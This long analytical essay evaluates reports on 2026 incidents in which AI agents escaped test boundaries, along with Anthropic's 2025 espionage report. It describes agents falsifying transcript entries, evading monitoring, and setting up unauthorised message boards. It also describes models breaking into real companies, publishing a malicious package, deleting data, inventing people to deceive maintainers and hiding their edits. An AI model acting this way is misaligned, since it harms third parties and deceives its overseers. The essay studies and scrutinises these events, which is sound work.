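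Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. More troublingly, Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the original write-up might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

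The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". They saw no sign that it had, but doubted that they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check, but they did not say whether OpenAI would have allowed one.

The records were not fully reliable either, since at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. The team may have missed better forgeries, but the researchers argue that they would then expect to see some of middling quality too, and they found none. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, especially since an earlier search for deception missed all the falsified entries.

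The short visits also left work unfinished. The team ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for different kinds of behaviour, but had no time to read much of the output from three of them, including the search for attempts to evade automated security and monitoring. The researchers wrote parts of the report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look things up. They describe one agent that other agents pressed to ruin its own chances for the good of the group, but they couldn't confirm whether it did so.

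### The dispute over independence

OpenAI called the work "an independent investigation" in its blog post of 26 August, but used a better and more modest description, "third-party assessment", in its technical report.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read the records. The comparison is partly fair. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, and it erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. But the team had nearly all the agents' transcripts for the week that mattered most to Hugging Face. These included the agents' reasoning, and crash investigators rarely have such a direct record of what a pilot was thinking.

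Politicians made similar complaints. Casar objected to "hand-picked investigators" and "six days of supervised access", and said this was no substitute for releasing the logs. Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times article of 3 September, which reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. In his letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused any of the team's requests and whether it had shared what it knew about the German wiki.

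Critics were sometimes careless with the report. Blumenthal wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. In the passage he cites, the agents gave up their own chances of passing to send back information about the scorer. Another Fortune (2026) article asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs, but Wijk and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the restarts and don't say that OpenAI discarded anything. The common claim that OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week is true of the data, but the agreement went back to 26 June. Greenblatt (2026) made the same mistake in his own summary of the report.

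The team itself provided the most serious evidence against its independence. The researchers explain in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their investigation might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. In response to OpenAI's comments, they corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

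This is a conflict of interest by the medical committee's definition, and it resembles the position of the Gujarat auditors who hoped the same plant would hire them again. The conflict exists even without a fee, because METR wants access from OpenAI. Disclosing the conflict was honest, but readers still can't tell which judgement calls it affected.

The researchers say they stand by their substantive claims. They also argue that bringing outsiders in early is valuable, and point out that OpenAI answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked. Greenblatt called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It is a good precedent for showing outsiders raw transcripts, which reveal far more than OpenAI's customers learned from CrowdStrike's unpublished work. But it would be harmful if other companies concluded that they may set the scope of an investigation, edit the result and still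 call it independent.

Some evidence also suggests that the arrangement didn't silence anyone. The researchers themselves published the terms that their critics now quote against them. According to Platformer, Cotra wrote on her own blog a few days after the report came out that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Somebody mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would hardly have written that, though many experts would dispute the claim. The report itself is much calmer, perhaps because OpenAI commented on its tone or because three authors had to agree on every sentence.

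### Which findings the terms could have affected

The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the counts, and the team had the full contents of the main board and tested the transcripts against those contents. The team had to trust OpenAI on some points, including its statement that the transcripts were unredacted, but it looked for signs of redaction and noticed none. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is also fairly reliable, because the team could quote the agents.

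Readers should be more cautious about the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks. It is the most reassuring result in the report but rests on some of the weakest evidence. Sol did the searching, and it tended to excuse the agents. The period covered also ended before agents took over OpenAI's research cluster, when they may have had more opportunity to hide things from the staff. The finding may well be true, but the terms of the investigation made it hard for the team to tell if it was false.

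Sol's share of the attack matters commercially because Sol is already on sale. The team estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, yet 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set (10%) came from Sol. Both figures could be right, because the set includes agents that used the message board without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also removed some of the team's explanation of how the internal model was trained and used. This redaction is the most likely to matter, because the removed text bears on whether similar behaviour could appear in OpenAI's products.

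The team states at the front of the report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI made none that were "important to our conclusions". This statement has some credibility because the researchers would damage their own reputations if it were false. But it covers only the conclusions they reached, and OpenAI's terms had already kept them from reaching any about the company's safeguards or response.

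The team's work also doesn't confirm OpenAI's own report. The researchers didn't see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims, so they didn't test the hundredfold reassurance or the statement that customer data was safe. The two reports also share some evidence, so agreement between them isn't always independent confirmation. OpenAI drew on the team's findings, and the team took technical details of the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

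The terms' greatest effect was to limit what the team could investigate. Within ten days of publication, the German wiki affair showed that the question about a broader pattern had been worth asking. Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the wiki by searching the open web, according to The Next Web. The METR and Redwood team had reported in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency among the models to set up unauthorised message boards, but it couldn't follow this up.

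The days after 13 July are a larger gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, noted that public evidence doesn't rule out that agents kept copies of themselves running inside OpenAI or sent their own parameters elsewhere. He doubts that they did, and nothing in either report suggests it. But the team had no transcripts from the attack on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI wrote the only account of those six days. Only OpenAI could have widened the team's scope to include those days, which is one of the better arguments for a standing investigator that doesn't need an invitation.

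## Test accidents reported by Anthropic, Meta and the UK government

OpenAI's admission of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar accidents. On 30 July it announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The UK government's testing institute, Meta and eventually Google reported similar accidents over the next seven weeks. Anthropic disclosed more than it had to, but its first report contained several claims that the company later had to correct or withdraw.

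### What Anthropic reported in July

Anthropic tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Outside firms build some of these exercises. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that exercises built by one such firm, Irregular, had a live internet connection, although Claude was told in its instructions that it was offline.

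Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, failed to reach its practice target and found a real company with the same name. It broke into that company's systems in four runs, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live service. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

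Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found all three, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

### Why three was a minimum

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, which it selected because it believed Claude could have reached the internet in them. AI agents did the searching, since people could not have read that many transcripts in a few days. An incident could escape in two ways. Anthropic might have left the run out of the selection, or the agents might have failed to recognise what had happened in it. The share of incidents that a search catches, after both kinds of miss, is its detection rate. A reader can use it to estimate the true number:

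estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Estimated incidents if the search found three |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 25% | 12 |

For example, if the selection included 80% of the runs that went wrong and the agents recognised 80% of those, the detection rate would be 64% and the estimate would be nearly five. Anthropic gave no detection rate in July. It could have estimated one by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the agents found.

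There were in fact at least four incidents. In August, gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR led Anthropic's staff to a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. One of these runs contained a break-in from January by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in a follow-up in September. The first search had therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents, and Anthropic had been wrong to date the earliest ones to April.

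Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". The result is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four known incidents again is a modest test of the search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

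More cases turned up within weeks. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 US visa applications in August and one in May through a public form. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Filling in a form is less serious than breaking into a company, so Anthropic's statement about severity may still be right. But Anthropic ran its wide search after the May application was submitted, and discovered the application only in late September. The search either did not cover that run, missed the application, or passed over it as minor.

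The July search found six bad runs out of 141,006, and that rate of about one in 23,500 can also make Claude's misbehavior look rarer than it is. A run could go wrong in this way only if the internet connection was open, and Anthropic did not say how many runs had an open connection. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

### Irregular's part

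Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", without explaining which company should have closed it. It acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and read more of the transcripts. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but didn't say how much of the responsibility was its own.

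Irregular has mostly given its side in short statements to reporters. On 30 July it thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency" and said its own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). When Meta reported an accident a week later, Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" and involved no sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September it confirmed that accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concluded that the seemingly separate breakouts were largely one supplier's problem.

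That correction is useful, but Anthropic's models got online in different ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection to the internet. According to Anthropic's follow-up, Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model went through the practice machines. One mistake could explain all of this, but Irregular's statements don't show how. Irregular also has a conflict of interest, because the four companies are its customers and contradicting them would be expensive. The companies have reason to welcome the word "misconfiguration", because it directs attention to the test environment and away from what their models did in it.

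Anthropic did not name the three organisations in July, so readers cannot compare its account with theirs. It also slightly overstated what it knew when it compared itself with OpenAI at the end of its post. It wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but had said earlier that it had reached only two of them and that neither had noticed. The visa applications are easier to check, because a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised the department's systems.

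### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic ended its July post with a list of differences between its accidents and OpenAI's. Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, and this distinction remains accurate. Anthropic also described its search as "proactive". That is fair in the sense that no victim had complained, but Anthropic searched in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The list's other two points concerned Claude's behaviour, and Anthropic's own research later undermined both.

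In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model not behaving as its developers intend) because, it said, Claude had believed the real systems were simulated. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". In September, it wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was Claude's own words.

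The September experiments explain the retreat. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same rate as before. It reliably gave up the plan only when the researchers told it outright that the target was live.

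Anthropic had also stressed in July that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic had warned at the time against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, but still listed this one among its grounds for "cautious optimism".

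The July post also understated the damage at one company. Anthropic wrote then that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September it added that the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user account. Anthropic shows the deletion in a timeline chart, but the text beside it says only that the model modified records. Anthropic may not have known this by 30 July, but it had already identified this incident as having the most serious impact.

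Later findings gave more support to Anthropic's claim about its safeguards. In July Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but it reported no test. It later found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three July incidents, and that a separate filter in its coding product would have blocked two. But the claim doesn't cover everyone who uses Claude, because some partners have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, as Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

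In the same August post, Anthropic wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the July incidents. This is true if internal security means protecting its own computers. But Anthropic also admitted that its security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. If it had reviewed them more fully, Anthropic might have caught the January break-in months earlier.

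Anthropic deserves a good deal of credit for running experiments that weakened its own reassurances and then publishing the results. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can check its interpretation. Its agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. METR gets eight weeks, with a possible extension, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

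### The UK institute reports on itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It tests companies' models before and after release and would normally check a provider's claims as an outsider, but on 4 August it had to report an accident in its own tests.

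According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. They found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When somebody objected, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code.

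AISI admitted that it had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the providers' filters, and that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also admitted that some of its instructions wrongly led agents to think the task had no permitted solution, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. These admissions are believable because they embarrass AISI, and some concern decisions that no outsider could have known about.

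But AISI also flattered itself. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" that had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures". Its general security monitoring did raise the alarm, but only on the last of the four days, and people outside AISI recognised and rejected the malicious code. AISI told businesses that this had happened in "a controlled evaluation", although its agents had been sending messages to strangers.

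AISI wrote that the most serious attempts failed and that it had found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) describes one example from a diagram in AISI's technical report. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. The effect stayed small because the tester was cautious, not because of anything AISI did.

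Because AISI has no model to sell, its report is some evidence against the suspicion, mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that developers staged such incidents to show off their tools. But AISI has its own interests, since it depends on the companies for access to models without the usual filters, and alarming results help to justify its existence. It described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although its own setup had made the accident possible.

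Anthropic's two-sentence account of the incident on 31 August said that Mythos 5 "took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet", and that it was running without cyber safeguards and "had been deliberately given internet access". This agrees with AISI's report, but Anthropic included the two details that point to the tester's choices and left out the invented people, the attempts to deceive real ones and the fact that its model took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI favoured the tester on one point, explaining that it had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

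Anthropic wrote in its September report that in its own four incidents Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" and did not coordinate with other agents. In AISI's tests, a Mythos 5 agent edited its posts to hide what it was doing, and one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents used. Anthropic disclosed that it had excluded the UK case and plans to study it separately, but a customer who reads only its report would get too favourable a picture of Mythos 5.

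### Meta's statement and Google's silence

Meta disclosed much less. According to Fortune (2026), it confirmed the story after The Information, a technology news site, broke it. In the statement that Willison reproduces, Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had then "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company's service.

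| | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | Meta, 5 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the report | Its own search after OpenAI's disclosure | An alert from its own security team | An article in The Information |
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 | Not given |
| Models | Named two of three | Named both | Not named |
| What the models did | Described for each incident | Described, with a longer technical report | One sentence |
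| Stated cause | A misunderstanding with Irregular, plus weak checks by both | Its own test design, plus the models' persistence | Irregular's misconfiguration |

SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the model's name came from The Information, which also reported that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. Meta's statement is too vague to show how much damage was done, and it blames only Irregular. If Irregular is right that Meta and Anthropic had the same problem, Anthropic's description of it as a "misunderstanding" suggests that the customer may have contributed. Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking about isolation, monitoring and who could authorise tests with weaker safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta's statement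 had not addressed any of these beyond blaming Irregular.

Google waited even longer to disclose its break-ins. It learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and decided that it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. By then it was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

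Google's reason for silence was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined that each company was real. This reason is weak because in one case the model had guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and outsiders can't check Google's judgement that this was harmless. Anthropic's replays also suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time.

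### Did OpenAI's disclosure make the others candid?

OpenAI's announcement probably prompted Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic began its search two days after the announcement and gave it as the reason. On 24 July, neither Irregular nor the victims who were later contacted knew about the break-ins, so Anthropic might well have kept them secret, but it published six days later and urged other labs to search their own records.

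This explanation fits Meta and Google less well. Irregular told the developers in late July, at about the time it heard from Anthropic, so Meta and Google had the information and Anthropic's example. Yet each went public only after journalists had the story. On 5 August, OpenAI published its own account of an accident in Irregular's tests, in a post that also covered AISI's incident.

A more cynical explanation is that companies attract less criticism when they report after someone else. Anthropic compared its accidents at length with a more dramatic one. Meta described its accident as similar to "previously-reported instances with other companies", which made it sound routine. Willison introduced Meta's news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". But if the prospect of less criticism were enough to make companies report, Google should have come forward in August, when three competitors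 had already received most of the criticism. Instead it waited, and the delay itself became part of the news.

The lower cost therefore better explains how Anthropic and Meta worded their reports than why anyone published. Anthropic's decision looks like candour, helped by good timing, while Meta and Google seem to have disclosed mostly because reporters pressed them. In July, Anthropic notified the victims three days after finding the incidents, but it told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, at least eight days after discovering them. White House officials responded that such reporting was "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that did not report.

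## Anthropic's 2025 report on an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025, eight months before it had to report accidents in its own tests, Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In this case, the company had more reason to dramatise the story than to play it down. The campaign very probably took place, but Anthropic published almost nothing that outsiders could use to check it. The report's best-known figure, that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, has no clear meaning.

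### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic released the 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025, with a shorter blog post of the same name. The report describes a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's investigators "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

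The group built software that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and tracked the results. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from one stage to the next. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Anthropic wrote in its blog post that, as far as it knew, this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

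In its report, Anthropic admitted that it could see only what the attackers did with Claude, that the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. These admissions are believable because they make the product look less capable. Anthropic described Claude's errors more mildly in its blog post, which probably had more readers, writing that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords or passed off public information as secret.

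Claude sometimes invented successes, so if Anthropic's main record was what Claude did and reported, the investigators needed another way to confirm that an intrusion had worked. The best evidence would have come from the victims. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" but didn't explain how it validated the intrusions.

Anthropic also left out when the attacks began. It detected them in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts as it found them. A month after the report, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Readers of a report about disrupting the campaign would have wanted to know that some of the attackers' accounts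 could therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic wrote that its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the figure, but it didn't publish the calculation. It also applied the percentage to different things. In the report, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", while in the blog post it carried out that share of "the campaign". Graham told Congress that it had automated that share of the work "that previously required humans to do".

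These are different quantities because tactical operations exclude preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the software was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Counting that work would lower Claude's share.

Measuring by time would put Claude's share of the work above the published range. In one example from the report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude takes two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator takes five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest times go with the operator's shortest, and the longest with the longest, Claude did about 95 to 97% of the work in these examples, measured by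 time. The published range may be a fair impression from people who had read the logs, but nobody should quote it as a measurement.

Anthropic's evidence shows more clearly that the attack was automated than how much judgement the attackers left to Claude. Its blog post first put the peak speed at "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the foot of the page. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes, rather than about a second. No person types three requests a second, but hackers have long used scanning software that works much faster. The attackers also ran many copies of Claude at once, so each copy may have been working quite slowly.

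Anthropic also argued that Claude must have been analysing stolen information because it took in far more data than it wrote out, but asking a chatbot to summarise a long file produces the same pattern.

Klein's account was more cautious than the headline. He told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that without AI it would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham gave Congress the same number and called it a preliminary estimate. Anthropic has not explained that estimate either, but an experienced hacker could at least dispute it.

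### What a threat intelligence report should contain

A conventional threat intelligence report describes traces of an attack that other defenders can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that attackers often reuse their tools and computers, so an organisation that finds the same traces can infer that the same campaign hit it. In a critique quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a security specialist who writes as djnn said these reports usually include web domains and file fingerprints linked to the campaign, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and recommendations. Authors also usually match the attackers' techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives security teams a common vocabulary.

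Indicators of compromise also let outsiders test whether the report is true. If Anthropic had published the address of one server and the dates the attackers used it, other companies could have searched their logs within days. Matches at chemical manufacturers and government agencies in September would have supported Anthropic's account, while evidence that the server belonged to a legitimate testing firm would have embarrassed the company. A company that publishes indicators accepts that risk, which is a good reason to trust it more.

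Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and no ATT&CK mapping. It described the attackers' tools by type, such as "network scanners", without naming them, and it gave the targets' industries but little about what the attackers took. Its main recommendation, that security teams should experiment with AI for defence, was sensible, but it also encouraged the use of products that Anthropic sells.

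Indicators would have helped outsiders check the attack itself, but not how much of the work the AI did. A target's logs can show that somebody scanned its network and from which address, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next step. To check that, outsiders would need to see the attackers' sessions with Claude. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Publishing whole sessions would have helped other attackers, but Anthropic could have released short, edited extracts.

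### The case for a Chinese state sponsor

In the report, Anthropic stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the blog post, it assessed this "with high confidence", which is the better wording because it makes clear that the claim is a judgement.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for linking the group to China, but said he couldn't reveal everything. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks, and that technical evidence from the network they used to hide their location pointed to China.

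The working hours are weak evidence because they are common to several Asian countries, and an impostor could imitate them. Neither man named the holiday, so nobody can check it against a calendar. The network evidence may well be strong, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

A later Anthropic case shows that working hours and targets are weak evidence of state sponsorship. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign government agencies. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic called this espionage but did not call it state-sponsored. It also warned that an attack's sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".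 In the same report, it described the 2025 campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic may have quietly retreated from "high confidence", or the wording may just be house style, since it used "suspected" for other state groups too.

Some experts found the choice of tool odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more likely build its own tool than risk detection by using Claude, and she suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. That seems inconsistent with their efforts to hide, although Anthropic is the only source for those efforts too. Graham thought the hackers had used Claude because it was especially good at coding and at working on its own.

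China's embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, but the embassy would presumably have denied a true accusation too. A link to China is plausible, but the claim that the state sponsored the attack rests mostly on evidence the public hasn't seen.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

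Many security professionals scorned the report. One consultant, quoted by The Stack, rated it "90% Flex 10% Value", and djnn thought it "smells like bullshit". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". He also said in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that the lack of indicators "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out".

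Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately. Klein told CyberScoop that technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, but that this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Graham later told Congress under oath that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI labs.

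This answers Beaumont's accusation fairly well. A company that made up an attack would be unwise to send the details to its competitors and notify the supposed victims, since any of them could expose it. These disclosures are the main reason to believe the campaign took place.

But Klein's reply also weakens two common defences of the report, since Anthropic did have indicators. The first defence is that an AI provider has none to give because its evidence consists of conversations on its platform. The second is Forrester's point that AI companies aren't security vendors, but Anthropic had already done a vendor's work by collecting the indicators and only had to publish them. It may have had good reasons not to, such as a police investigation or innocent people whose computers the attackers had used. Klein gave no such reason to CyberScoop, and BleepingComputer's requests for technical information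 went unanswered. Secrecy was also unlikely to keep the attackers from learning they had been caught, since Anthropic had banned their accounts.

Other critics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity or political influence. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun believed that Anthropic wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest of his own, because Meta released open-weight models at the time. The report doesn't call for restrictions on such models.

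Anthropic used the case to argue for policies a month later, when Graham asked Congress to expand government testing of AI models, improve the sharing of threat intelligence and keep advanced chips from China. Limits on chips would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to stress that the attackers were Chinese. It may also believe that China is dangerous, and outsiders can't separate the two motives.

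The Stack also recalled a disputed claim from 2024, when Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton replied that he had been writing for a non-expert audience. The episode is a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's claims about its models' hacking skills, but it has little bearing on whether somebody misused Claude in 2025.

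The weakest objection was disbelief that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, expressing this doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing their steps. Those models were newer and stronger, so the break-in doesn't prove what Claude did ten months earlier, but it is no longer reasonable to reject Anthropic's account because it sounds impossible.

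### What outsiders have confirmed

No government, victim or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own records. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* still used words such as "reportedly" and "purported" to describe it. The victims' silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because a company that lost data to spies has good reason to keep quiet, and a government agency may too. Hugging Face was unusual in publishing its own account in 2026.

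Several sources that appear to confirm Anthropic's report only repeat it. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign lists more than twenty techniques but cites a single reference for all of them. MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic about the culprit, which it calls a "likely China nexus" actor.

The congressional hearing added detail but no second firsthand account of the attack. Royal Hansen, a security vice president at Google, testified beside Graham and referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" without confirming or disputing it. One congressman asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Another asked how much the department and CISA can see when attackers misuse AI tools. Graham couldn't answer either question, but threat intelligence isn't his job, so this doesn't show that the government was uninvolved.

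Some later accounts exaggerated what Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had written that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few, but CyberScoop reported at the start of its article that the hackers had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the invitation to the hearing, described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which was more modest than Anthropic's wording. Three weeks later, one of the chairmen who had signed the invitations spoke of "little to no human interaction".

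Some accounts also described the targets as American. Graham's written testimony called them "foreign governments and global companies", but a congressman at the same hearing spoke of an attack on "U.S. organizations". *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's commentary for the security training company SANS, referred to "approximately 30 US targets". Anthropic didn't write any of this, but a vague report is easy to exaggerate, and a list of indicators or the countries involved would have made some of these mistakes less likely.

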